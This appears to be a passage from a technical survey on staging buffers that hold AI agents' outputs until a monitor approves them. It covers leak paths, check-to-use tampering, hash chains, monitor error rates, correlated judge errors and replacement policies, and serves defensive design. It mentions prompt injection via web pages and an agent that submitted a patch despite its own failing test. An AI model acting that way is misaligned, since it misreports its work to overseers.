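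XFlow slightly lowered task success in retail, by 2.3 points with Qwen and 1.8 with DeepSeek. But the plain agent had broken the rules in some of its successful runs, and the share of tasks completed within the rules stayed the same for Qwen and rose for DeepSeek. The compliance scores probably favor XFlow, because Li, Peng and colleagues derived them from the policy text, which is also the natural source for XFlow's rules. Qwen still complied in only 82.5 percent of telecom runs under XFlow, so enforcement didn't cover everything the policy required.

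XFlow also improved accuracy on questions about long documents by 2.4 points with Qwen and 0.9 with DeepSeek. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real software, the pass rate rose from 77.4 to 79.8 percent. The closest example of a buffer in use is one of these bugs, in the Django web framework. The plain agent submitted a patch although its own test had just failed. XFlow withheld a similar patch and had the agent keep revising, and the next version passed the official tests.

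All these scores measure the whole system, including its division of work into stages, its computed checks and its feedback to agents. Li, Peng and colleagues didn't compare XFlow with a version that shared outputs immediately, so the scores don't show how much holding outputs back contributed.

The runtime also has to block ways of reaching the held text other than the shared notebook described earlier. Many pipelines pass the full conversation, including the researcher's message, to the next agent. A shared memory may automatically summarize the researcher's turn, or a cache may return the researcher's reply when another agent makes the same request. The researcher may also have saved a draft in a folder that the analyst can open. Refusals can leak the text too, since PatchBoard shows agents recent rejection feedback about the part of the document they are working on, and feedback that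 quoted the refused figure would reveal it.

The safer default is to build each consumer's input only from approved records. XFlow assembles an agent's prompt from the agent's instructions and the symbols that the current stage declares as inputs. PatchBoard's kernel similarly gives each agent a limited view of the shared document. Neither method helps if an agent has a file tool that can open another agent's folder, so the runtime must also restrict tools.

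L3M controls what tools can do by using tokens, objects in the program that each carry a permission, such as access to certain folders or websites. A tool can't perform an operation without the matching token, and the model can't create one. A malicious web page may lead the model to try to open a forbidden file, but the attempt fails. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that people remain a way around these controls, since no token covers what the model writes to a human or what the human then pastes somewhere else.

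### The gap between check and use

If anyone changes the researcher's output after the monitor approves it but before the analyst reads it, the analyst reads text the monitor never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied such flaws in agents that check something external, such as a file or a web service's reply, and act on it later. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, they combined three countermeasures: rewriting prompts, monitoring the checked data for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between calls. The share of executed runs with a flaw fell only from 12 to 8 percent. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that later work found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan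 and its action. The flaw is easier to prevent in a staging buffer, since the runtime owns the store and can refuse changes to an approved record.

Version numbers and hashes both help the gate confirm that the text it releases is the text that was approved. A version number is enough if every change goes through the runtime, which raises the number each time, but it doesn't reveal changes made directly to the underlying file. A cryptographic hash does, because it is a short value computed from the file's bytes, and in practice any edit changes it.

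ContextNest links the hashes of successive versions:

chain hash(n) = SHA-256(chain hash(n−1) : content hash(n) : version(n) : editor(n) : time(n))

Each SHA-256 hash is computed partly from the one before it, so changing an old entry, its author or its date invalidates every later hash. This reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. SHA-256 is a standard function that anyone can compute, so an attacker who could rewrite the entire store could also recompute the whole chain. To detect this, the verifier needs a copy of a recent hash that the attacker couldn't reach.

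### When later steps read the wrong text

Hashes help only if the pipeline checks them at the right moment and stops when they don't match. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, using a pipeline in which a language model judges individual steps in recorded agent runs. One program builds text packets for the judge and a list of their expected hashes. Another copies the packets to a staging folder and compares the hashes, and scripts then send the packets to the judge. In the tests, a small program replaced the judge and recorded the exact bytes it received.

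In one test, the build produced a packet with a missing tool call and reported an error. The researchers deliberately continued, and the staging step accepted the packet because the build had computed the expected hash from the same defective text. In another test, they altered a packet after it had passed staging, and the stand-in judge read the altered version.

They then ran 19 constructed fault cases under four policies. P0 continues after errors. P1 stops when a step fails or a required checker doesn't report success. P2 also records the hash of each packet's exact bytes at staging and checks it before the packets go out and again when the judge reads them. P3 adds a check that every tool result in the source records matches a tool call.

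| Fault | Cases | Outcome under P0 | First policy to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call deleted or changed during the build | 5 | Judge read altered packet | P1 |
| Tool call deleted after the build | 1 | Judge read altered packet | P1 |
| Invalid data in a source record | 1 | Judge read altered packet | P1 |
| Expected hash corrupted | 3 | Judge read a sound packet after staging had failed | P1 |
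| Build failed with old output still present | 1 | Judge read the old output | P1 |
| Packet changed after staging | 3 | Judge read altered packet | P2 |
| Extra file in the staging folder | 1 | Run finished with the extra file | P2 |
| Tool result with no matching call | 3 | Judge read altered packet | P3 |
| Leftover script from an earlier run | 1 | Script never ran | None |

Stopping on failure handled 11 of the 19 cases, more than the hash checks added, but that count depends on which faults the team chose to construct. Xia and colleagues wrote the cases knowing the code and developed the controls on the same data, which came from a single pipeline. The results show how each fault gets through, but not how common these faults are elsewhere.

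A change to a packet's line endings between the build and staging, which wasn't among the 19 faults, would probably get past all four policies. The staging program converts the line endings back before it computes the hash, so the check passes even though the judge receives different bytes from those the build produced. Computing the hash from the exact bytes at build time would fix this. Another hash check in the pipeline could never fail, because it compared a text with a hash that the checker had just made from the same text.

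The pipeline also had a defect that no hash could reveal. The original packet-building program left out every structured tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps to be judged were blank, yet the packets still matched their hashes. The judges' answers didn't reliably reveal the problem either. On the 26 blank steps that the benchmark labels as errors, a judge based on Claude Opus 5 declined to decide every time, while one based on GPT-5.6-terra reported an error in 20. The GPT-based judge also reported errors in 13 of the 27 blank steps that were correct. A buffer's monitor could likewise return a confident verdict on a text missing its most important part.

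The gap is smallest when the gate delivers the same bytes it has just checked. If the gate gives the analyst a file path instead, the analyst's file tool has to check the hash as it reads. The Claude judge's file tool did not check the hash in the evaluation.

### Pinning an approved file

L3M applies the same principle to Makefiles, which list the commands for building software. An agent may edit a Makefile, but only a human can approve it. The approval command hashes the Makefile, the files it includes by name and the scripts it calls, and saves the hashes where no agent session can write. The runtime executes the Makefile only while the hashes match, so any edit to these files withdraws the approval until a human reviews the Makefile again. The model also can't add its own arguments to an approved command.

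Hashing only the approved Makefile would not be enough, because an agent could rewrite a script that the Makefile calls without changing the Makefile itself. Similarly, if a report loads its figures from a separate table and the monitor approves only the prose, a later change to the table alters what the user sees without changing the approved file.

Eisenach and colleagues also describe a build in which one agent writes and compiles a program and another runs it. A parent agent passes the finished program by its hash to the second agent, which can't modify it. The paper proves some of L3M's individual checks mathematically but only argues that the checks work together.

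### Approvals that go out of date

An approved value can go out of date when someone corrects another value in the pipeline, as well as when the outside world changes. For example, a monitor might check the analyst's arithmetic and approve an 8.3 percent increase in Boeing's costs, calculated from a cost of 71.2 billion dollars. If someone later corrects that cost to 63.1 billion, the growth rate still has its approval and a matching hash, but it no longer follows from the cost.

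XFlow's freshness field tracks whether a computed value is out of date. The runtime records which symbols the value depends on and marks it as stale when one of them changes. Recalculation produces a new version. Freshness is separate from the approval state, so a value can be both committed and stale. A workflow rule can require a fresh value before the next stage starts.

A growth rate can be recalculated from its formula, but the writer has to run again to update the paragraph about "cost headwinds", and the monitor has to check the new text. If a developer omits the paragraph's dependency on the growth rate from the workflow, the corrected rate could end up next to an old explanation of an increase.

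PatchBoard covers a shorter interval. An agent can include in its patch the value it saw when it started, and the kernel rejects the patch if that value has since changed. This check prevents the analyst from submitting a growth rate based on a cost that someone corrected during the calculation. It doesn't help if the correction comes after the kernel has accepted the patch.

In ContextNest, a reference to another document can point to its latest published version or to its version at a numbered checkpoint, a snapshot of which versions were current at one moment. Pointing to the latest version picks up corrections, but it can combine documents that nobody has reviewed together. A checkpoint keeps the combination consistent and reproducible, but it also keeps any errors that have since been corrected. ContextNest's developers used 30 queries to test the risk of using outdated versions. Selecting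 only current published documents gave acceptable answers in 97 percent of cases, compared with 90 to 93 percent for keyword search, a difference of about one or two queries.

None of these mechanisms automatically detects a change outside the system. If Boeing filed an amended report, every symbol in XFlow would remain fresh until someone fetched the new filing. If the record includes the filing's hash, the gate can compare it with the current version's hash before releasing the figure, but this requires another fetch. A mismatch would show that the filing had changed, but the monitor would still have to check whether the cost had changed.

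## How the monitor checks a held output

A monitor can be a rule that runs in microseconds or a person who takes a day. The table lists the usual kinds of check, ordered roughly from fewest to most resources needed, and shows how each would apply to the researcher's cost figure in the Boeing pipeline.

| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and schema rules | The expected fields, types and ranges | An empty answer, or text where a number belongs | A wrong number in the right format |
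| Comparison with a source | The filing and the right line in it | 71.2 where the filing has 63.1 | An error in the filing itself |
| Signals of the producer's uncertainty | The model's token probabilities and past runs with known outcomes | A guess between several figures | A confident mistake |
| A model as judge | The task, the output and preferably the filing | Faulty reasoning and unsupported claims | Without the filing, a plausible wrong figure |
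| Several models in agreement | The same material for each model | One model's slip | Mistakes that the models share |
| A person | The filing, the task and enough time | A question that was wrong from the start | Whatever the reviewer has no time to read |

### The arithmetic of one check

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and the monitor rejects 80 percent of the faulty outputs and 5 percent of the sound ones. It then rejects 80 faulty outputs and 45 sound ones, and approves 20 faulty outputs and 855 sound ones. So 20 of the 875 approved outputs (2.3 percent) are faulty, and 45 of the 125 rejections (36 percent) are mistaken.

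In general, let p be the share of outputs that are faulty, d the share of faulty outputs that the monitor catches, and f the share of sound outputs that it rejects:

faulty share of promoted outputs = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

mistaken share of rejections = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pd]

Both results depend on p, so they change when the same monitor checks a different producer's outputs. If only 1 percent of outputs are faulty, the faulty share of promoted outputs falls to 0.2 percent, but 86 percent of the rejections are mistaken. An engineer who looks only at the rejections might mistake an improvement in the producer for a decline in the monitor.

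The formulas also help interpret published error rates. Singh and Pawar reviewed 266 interventions by their number-matching program, found one that was wrong, and reported a false positive rate of 0.4 percent. That figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not f. The planted errors increased the number of correct rejections, so the same program would have a higher share of mistaken rejections if errors were rarer.

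Many monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the monitor rejects an output. The figures below are invented, again with a 10 percent fault rate, but any imperfect score involves a similar trade-off.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Sound outputs rejected | Promoted outputs still faulty | Rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 1% | 4.3% | 13% |
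| Middle | 80% | 5% | 2.3% | 36% |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 0.7% | 65% |

The best setting depends on what each error costs. If q is the probability that an output is faulty, the monitor should reject it when

q × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × cost of a false rejection

If missing a faulty output is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the monitor should reject any output with more than a 10 percent chance of being faulty. This works only if the monitor's scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the outputs scored at 10 percent is faulty. A language model's stated confidence may not be calibrated, so the operator has to check it against labeled examples first.

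A monitor's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is a poor guide to its usefulness. The monitor in the first example is 93.5 percent accurate, while one that approves everything is 90 percent accurate and useless. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a better measure, verifier gain:

gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

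Gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the producer kept trying until the monitor approved an answer. The monitor in the example has a gain of 97.7 − 90 = 7.7 percentage points, and the one that approves everything has a gain of zero. Lu and colleagues tested gain with up to ten attempts per question and found that it predicted the actual improvement well.

### Format rules and levels of a task

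*VReAct* includes a pilot study of simple rules for checking an agent's output. The agent, running on a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, answered five questions that each required it to chain four facts from a set of paragraphs. Seven rules checked its answers for problems such as an empty reply, a tool error or the wrong type of answer. A question that begins with "Who", for example, needs a person or an organization. Other rules checked the agent's plans. The rules made 24 rejections, eight of which led to a different answer that passed. *VReAct* counts these eight as corrections, although a new answer only had to be accepted, not correct.

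Agents without any checks answered none of the five questions and kept calling tools until they reached a limit. With the rules and no separate planning step, the agent answered four of the five correctly, and a second run gave identical results. But this version also had controls on the agent's loop, such as a block on repeating identical tool calls. The researchers acknowledge that those controls alone may explain why it finished.

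VReAct also matches each verifier to one level of the task. A unit check compares a step's result with its instruction, an integration check compares the combined results with the plan, and an acceptance check compares the final answer with the original request. The level at which a verifier rejects an output indicates where the fault arose.

One of the five questions shows why a single level isn't enough. The task is to name the son of an Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. It then looked for a navigator connected with that region and got the wrong man, Giovanni Battista Caviglia. Next it looked for whoever had explored the east coast of "the region" in the previous result, although that result was a person, and got James Cook. By then it could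 no longer reach the correct answer, Sebastian Cabot.

Every completed step had passed its unit check, because each result was non-empty, had the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. An integration rule could have stopped the chain without calling a model, by comparing the type one step returned with the type the next step expected. The pilot did not include integration checks, so how often such a rule would help is unknown. In the Boeing pipeline, a similar rule could reject a growth rate the analyst calculated from one full-year cost and one quarterly cost, even if both figures matched the filing.

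### Comparison with a source

A program that compares numbers has to allow for rounding. Singh and Pawar's gates accepted differences of up to 2 percent, so that an agent could write $71 billion for $71.2 billion. If the true cost is $63.1 billion, that tolerance accepts anything from about $61.8 billion to $64.4 billion. If the program accepts any number that appears in the filing, it will also pass last year's cost labeled as this year's. The comparison is much safer if the researcher has to supply the line and period with the figure.

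Prose is harder to compare, because a sentence can mix several claims and express them in new words. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that intercepts messages between agents and checks each claim in them. GPT-4o-mini first splits each message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. A small entailment model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, then compares each claim with those the system has already confirmed. The layer labels a claim green if it follows from the confirmed ones, red if it contradicts them, and yellow otherwise.

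A red claim blocks the whole message, which goes back to its sender with the conflicting evidence. The low-intervention policy forwards yellow claims with an uncertainty label. The balanced policy sends yellow claims for a fuller check only if they come from influential agents, such as those that summarize or decide, and the strict policy sends all of them. The fuller check uses a knowledge base and GPT-4o-mini. Even the strict policy labels and forwards claims that this check cannot resolve, so the layer is not a complete staging buffer. Hu found that such labels often disappear when another agent summarizes the text.

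A green message can also be false. If the system confirms an incorrect figure of $71.2 billion for Boeing's cost, later messages that repeat it will be green, and a message with the correct figure will be red.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in three agent frameworks on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge tasks. They planted one false claim in each run. Under the low-intervention policy, 88 percent of runs ended with a usable result free of that claim, compared with 91 percent under the balanced policy and 93 percent under the strict one. The share was 32 percent when each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. In two thirds of the runs, they gave the claim official or urgent wording to make it more convincing. Most other experiments on monitors use accidental errors or random stand-ins for them, which are easier cases than outputs shaped to win approval.

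They also removed parts of the layer one at a time. Without any defense, 2.2 percent of runs ended free of the planted claim. A version that checked claims but didn't block or return them reached only 3.1 percent, although it used more tokens than any other version. This is some of the most direct evidence that checking claims does little unless the layer can also block or return them. A version that blocked messages but didn't split them into claims reached 40 percent, but results varied widely between runs.

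The entailment model's most dangerous error is to mark an unsupported claim green, because the claim then skips the fuller check. On a set of hand-labeled claims, the small version of the model marked 2.3 percent of the unsupported claims green, compared with 20.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini and none for a larger version. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 52 claims, 44 of them unsupported, in which case the small model would have made one such error and GPT-4o-mini nine. The small model would also have recognized only four of the eight supported claims, compared with seven for GPT-4o-mini. It is a reasonable first screen because it passed so few unsupported claims, but it sends more supported claims on for the fuller check than GPT-4o-mini would.

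### Signals of the producer's uncertainty

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the probability is spread over several candidates, the model is less sure of what to write, and a monitor can measure this without knowing the right answer. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. A model that gives equal probability to two figures has an entropy of 1 bit at that point, and one that gives 99 percent probability to one of them and 1 percent to the other has an entropy of 0.08 bits.

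In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) used such signals to detect an agent that was about to make the group fail. In their main test, two agents play a guessing game. One knows what the culprit looks like and the other knows what ten suspects look like, and they exchange questions and answers until the first agent names someone.

At each turn, the monitor computes the entropy and two other statistics describing the shape of the distribution at each place where the agent mentions a suspect, then takes the highest value of each. A simple classifier uses some of these values, and in some versions the turn number, to predict whether the game will succeed. Barbi and colleagues trained classifiers on 210 games with known outcomes, chose the best on another 90 and tested it on 180 more. When the predicted chance of success fell below a threshold,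 the system restarted the game before the agent's action took effect.

With one restart allowed, the success rate rose by 6.1 percentage points with GPT-4o, 10.6 with Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 with Qwen-2.5-72B. A second chance would help even if the restarts were badly timed, so it matters how weaker monitors compare. With Qwen, the agents won 59.8 percent of games without a monitor, 62.0 with the worst classifier and 70.1 with the best. Games took about 31 turns on average with either classifier, so the extra turns helped little unless the monitor restarted the right games.

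Barbi and colleagues also tried the method on a simulation in which agents share a fishing ground and lose it if they catch too much. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the fish stock survived in 55 percent of games, up from 35 percent. That is a difference of only four games out of 20, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The team examined 50 of the monitor's alarms in the guessing game with Llama. In 24 cases an agent had shared false information, and in 14 an agent had repeated questions, lost track of its role or forgotten something it had heard. They found no fault in the other 12. This suggests that up to 24 percent of the monitor's rejections are mistaken, but the examination did not measure how many faults the monitor missed.

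The method needs access to token probabilities, which not every model provider offers, although the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens were enough here. It also needs past runs with known outcomes. Its main weakness is that a model can be confident and wrong. If the researcher reads the cost from the wrong column of a table, it may still copy every digit with near certainty. Singh and Pawar's experiment could not have tested this kind of monitor, because a script planted the errors and they did not affect the model's probabilities.

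### A model as judge

A model acting as a judge can assess things that rules cannot, such as whether a passage supports a conclusion. In exploratory runs with larger models, VReAct's agents stopped getting stuck and instead gave fluent answers based on the wrong person or place. The judge rejected some of these answers after they had passed every rule. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

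The judge's instructions also matter. In the pilot, the judge that reviewed plans rejected all five it saw, usually objecting that the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so no revision could have satisfied the judge. The judge that reviewed answers caught a reply that was only an unfilled placeholder, which all seven rules had missed. The researchers then added an eighth rule, in three lines of code, to catch this problem. They suggest using a judge this way during development, turning the problems it repeatedly catches into rules, and keeping it at run time only for problems of meaning.

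Access to the source matters more than the judge's capability for catching wrong values that look plausible. Suppose 10 percent of the researcher's cost figures are wrong and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the correct ones. A judge without the filing will reject about the same share of wrong and correct figures. In the formulas above, d then equals f, so the faulty share of promoted outputs is p, or 10 percent. A stricter threshold makes the judge reject more outputs, but 10 percent of those it approves are still wrong. A more capable judge has the same problem, because the information it needs is in the filing.

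Real judges without a source do better than this because some wrong values look odd. The models that Singh and Pawar compared caught 71 to 98 percent of the altered percentages and 49 to 86 percent of the altered dollar amounts. The best models may also have memorized some of the filings, which are public, but that would not help them check a company's unpublished accounts.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine sets of problems. Their judges saw only the problem and the proposed answer. Verification brought larger gains in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where a judge can test an answer against the problem itself. Gains were smaller on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving one. A judge that is given a source can check a factual answer against it, and a judge with a search tool can do the same if it finds the right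 document.

Giving the judge the whole filing also has a drawback, because the judge may pick the wrong line. VReAct proposes asking a narrower question, such as whether a particular passage supports the answer. The judge then depends on whatever selected the passage, and it won't notice a problem elsewhere in the document.

### Errors that producer and judge share

The judge in VReAct's pilot was the same model as the agent it checked, so it was likely to be wrong in the same places. Lu and colleagues tested this by having models check their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from unrelated families. Self-checking brought the smallest gains and checking across families the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong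 answers from unrelated families.

Similarity seems to be part of the reason, since models approved each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more alike. Another possible reason is that newer reasoning models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer mistakes to find when the same model checks it again. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of its solutions and DeepSeek's models in 73 percent, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. All the models in the study had at most 72 billion parameters, so these effects may be larger or smaller in today's largest models.

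A monitor from a different company may still make the same errors as the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with an expected 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

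One simulation used a judge that marks other models' answers by comparing them with its own. If both models make the same mistake, the judge marks it correct, which is a miss. If the producer is right and the judge is wrong, the judge rejects a correct answer. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A team that uses an older, cheaper model to monitor a better one should therefore expect more false rejections as well as misses.

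If a monitor shares errors with the producer, it can look better in testing than it is in use. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of the errors in a test set drawn from many models, but only 50 percent of those made by the producer it will monitor. In the first example, 5.5 percent of promoted outputs would then be faulty, rather than 2.3 percent. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure error rates separately for each pair of model and judge.

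### Several models in agreement

Adding judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked groups of models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

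The main group had five small open models with two kinds of prompt each, for ten judges in total. With ρ = 0.206, the formula gives 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5. This number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain. It doesn't mean that three or four judges would vote as accurately as ten.

| Group | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
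|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, one prompt each | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six large models and five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

These results come from 400 pairs of responses in RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. The three leading models from different companies were the most accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Voting improved on their average accuracy by only about one point. On 300 pairs from a second benchmark, on safety, their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, below their individual average of 71 percent. The mixed group did better, with 71.3 percent.

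Correlation between judges' misses can greatly increase the share of faults that get through a buffer. If two independent judges each miss 20 percent of faults, both miss the same fault 4 percent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, both miss it 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 13 percent, of the time. The correlation in Hossain and colleagues' study comes from preference judgments made without a source, so it may differ for a factual check in which every judge has the filing.

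Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on grading tasks. The two kinds made correlated errors, and cascades that combined them brought only small gains. The cause is unclear, but the judges may have read the grading rules too literally or not known conventions that the human graders took for granted. For the Boeing figure, a program that reads the filing would probably add more than another model that judges the prose, because the program would use different evidence.

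### A person as the monitor

A human monitor can question the task as well as the answer. A financial analyst might notice that the report should have used operating costs instead of the cost of goods sold, or might call the company about a strange figure. A human monitor needs the same evidence as any other monitor, including the filing.

Because people are slow, a team may want them to review only the outputs that an automated monitor has rejected. In the first example, the reviewer checks 125 outputs instead of 1,000 and can approve the 45 that are sound, but never sees the 20 faulty outputs that the monitor approved. If faults are rarer, most of the rejected outputs are sound, and the reviewer becomes tempted to approve everything.

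The team can correct for this by also giving the reviewer a random sample of approved outputs. A sample of 200 would contain four or five faulty ones on average. That is too few for a precise estimate, but without such a sample the team has no direct way to measure how many faults its monitor misses in normal use.

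## What happens after the verdict: promotion, replacement, retry or escalation

After the monitor returns a verdict, the runtime must choose what the consumer can read. It has several options when the monitor refuses an output, but little to decide when the monitor approves one. The procedure below combines rules from the systems in this section with the earlier checks on stale inputs, though no single system implements all of it.

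```
decide(output):
    if an input has changed or the deadline has passed:
        expire the output
    else if the monitor approves it:
        promote it
    else if a trusted source gives the right value,
            and the output is not itself a replacement:
        store that value as a new version and run decide() on it
    else if the monitor names a fault,
            and the step has attempts left:
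        return the output to the responsible step with the reasons
    else if a person can review it before the deadline:
        send it to that person with the evidence
    else:
        release an explicit "no answer"
```

In the Boeing pipeline, the monitor rejects $71.2 billion and the filing gives $63.1 billion, so the runtime stores the filing's figure as a replacement and has it checked. The runtime tries replacement before retry because looking up a figure is more reliable than rerunning the model that got it wrong. It checks for expiry first because even an output that would pass may be out of date. The deadline also covers cases where the monitor never returns a verdict.

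Two or three attempts per step is a reasonable starting limit. More attempts produce more correct outputs, but also more wrong ones that the monitor misses.

### Four kinds of replacement

Replacements differ in where the new content comes from, and so in what can go wrong with it.

| Replacement | In the Boeing pipeline | Suitable check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value corrected from a source | $63.1 billion, with the page and line | A separate program rereads that line, including its label, year and unit | The value comes from the wrong line or year |
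| Rewrite by another model | A new version of the paragraph on costs | A monitor other than the rewriting model compares every claim with the filing | The rewrite adds an error to a sentence that was right |
| Safe default | Last year's approved cost, labeled as last year's | A person approves the default in advance, and the runtime checks that the label is present | The next agent treats it as this year's cost |
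| Explicit "no answer" | "Cost unavailable: the figure did not match the filing" | The runtime checks that the next step can accept a missing value | The next agent fills the gap with a guess |

A correction from a source changes the least and is the easiest to check, while a rewrite is more flexible but needs the most checking. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) describes FINCH-ZK, a system that compares answers from different models to find likely false statements and then makes targeted corrections. Rewriting only the suspect passages leaves less new text to verify. However, Kim and colleagues' results on shared errors suggest that agreement between models does not show that the new text is right.

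An explicit "no answer" is often better than a plausible default. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for preparing robot training data that labels every physical quantity as measured, fitted, assumed or unknown. For example, a short video can't show an object's mass, so the system varies the mass across simulations instead of using one unsupported number. A financial report can similarly give a range for the growth rate, or leave the rate out and explain why.

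### Who checks the replacement

If the monitor writes a correction and the gate releases it at once, the analyst reads unverified text, which the buffer was supposed to prevent. The correction may also look more trustworthy than the researcher's original, because the record shows that the output went through a check.

DataFarm avoids this by strictly separating roles. Its verifiers and reviewers can admit or reject work but can't change it, and no component both proposes a fact and certifies it. A staging buffer can follow the same rule and still allow replacements if the monitor, or a separate repair program, submits the correction as a new version and a different component checks it.

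The second check has to be actually independent. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a description of tools for using language models in economic theory, points out that a verifier's failure to refute a claim doesn't prove the claim. The verifier will miss any error it shares with the proposer, so for the Boeing cost, the checker should find the line in the filing on its own.

The same applies to people. In the pipeline system described in *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026), a person takes over when a stage has used up its retries, corrects the output and puts it into the shared store so that the pipeline can resume. The paper doesn't mention any check on that correction. A reviewer who types 61.3 instead of 63.1 would introduce an error of almost 2 billion dollars. That error would pass a format check, but comparing the number with the filing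 would catch it, just as it caught the researcher's mistake.

### Corrections that the next agent dropped

A replacement also has to reach the consumer in a form the consumer will use. The gates in Singh and Pawar's experiment only attached a note telling the next agent to use the corrected figure, and didn't replace anything.

Only one of the gates' 266 interventions was a false alarm, but in 87 cases the next agent dropped the wrong figure without adopting the right one, leaving the report without a number. Singh and Pawar call this suppression without restoration and attribute it to the agents' failure to follow instructions. The gates detected 76.9 percent of the errors, but the pipeline fully corrected only 54.0 percent. The correction rate was 26.6 percent even in the pipeline with no checks, so the gates don't account for all of the 54.0 percent.

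Reports from the gated pipeline also scored lower on quality, averaging 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for the pipeline with a single check at the end. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference mainly to the missing numbers. The score measures internal consistency, and the evaluator had no access to the correct figures, so a fluent report built on the incorrect $71.2 billion figure could score higher than an accurate report with a missing number.

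The size of the drop is also uncertain. The pipeline with no checks scored 4.16, which differs by 0.28 points from the score of the pipeline with an end check. The end check couldn't change the reports, so that difference is probably due to chance. The gated pipeline scored 0.23 below the one with no checks, which is an even smaller difference. The 87 gaps are better evidence of a problem than the quality score.

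As a remedy, Singh and Pawar propose putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input, so that the agent doesn't have to act on a note. They haven't tested this, but a staging buffer makes it straightforward. The runtime builds the analyst's input from approved records, and the record for the cost contains 63.1. The analyst never receives 71.2, so it doesn't have to resolve a conflict between the two numbers.

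Replacement works well for a raw figure but less well later in the pipeline. In the example, an increase of 8.3 percent to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. With the correct figure of $63.1 billion, Boeing's costs fell by about 4 percent. Changing only the dollar amount in the analyst's finished text would leave a growth rate with the wrong sign, so the runtime also has to rerun the steps that used the wrong value.

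### Rerunning only the failed stage

If no source supplies the right value, the producer can try again. A retry takes more work when more of the pipeline has to run again. At a 2026 workshop of VLDB, a database conference, Asthana, DeLuca and Patel of IBM Research presented a way to limit that work. In their design, each stage reads only the stored results it has declared as inputs, and a program checks the format of its output before saving it. If the check fails, the same stage runs again on the same inputs, with the error message added.

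Asthana and colleagues compared this system with a single large prompt and with a fixed sequence of stages that reruns the failed stage and everything after it. The two tasks were diagnosing a fault in a server cluster and debugging a program spread over two files. They ran each version ten times with GPT-4.

| Tokens used | Single prompt | Fixed sequence | Rerun of failed stage only |
|---|---|---|---|
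| Server fault, normal run | 904 | 2,553 | 2,716 |
| Server fault, recovery from one failure | 904 | 1,632 | 436 |
| Debugging, normal run | 703 | 2,181 | 2,225 |
| Debugging, recovery from one failure | 703 | 933 | 460 |

In the server task, rerunning one stage used 73 percent fewer tokens than rerunning the rest of the sequence. The saving depends on finding the failure before later stages use the output, which a buffer makes possible.

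The staged system compares less favorably with the single prompt. It used 1,812 more tokens in a normal run, and each recovery saved 468, so a run would need four failures before the staged system used fewer tokens. Only 2 of 100 stage executions failed the format check naturally in the server task, and none of 40 did in the debugging task. All versions gave correct answers in every run. The better argument for stages is that an engineer can see where a failure occurred and correct a small record.

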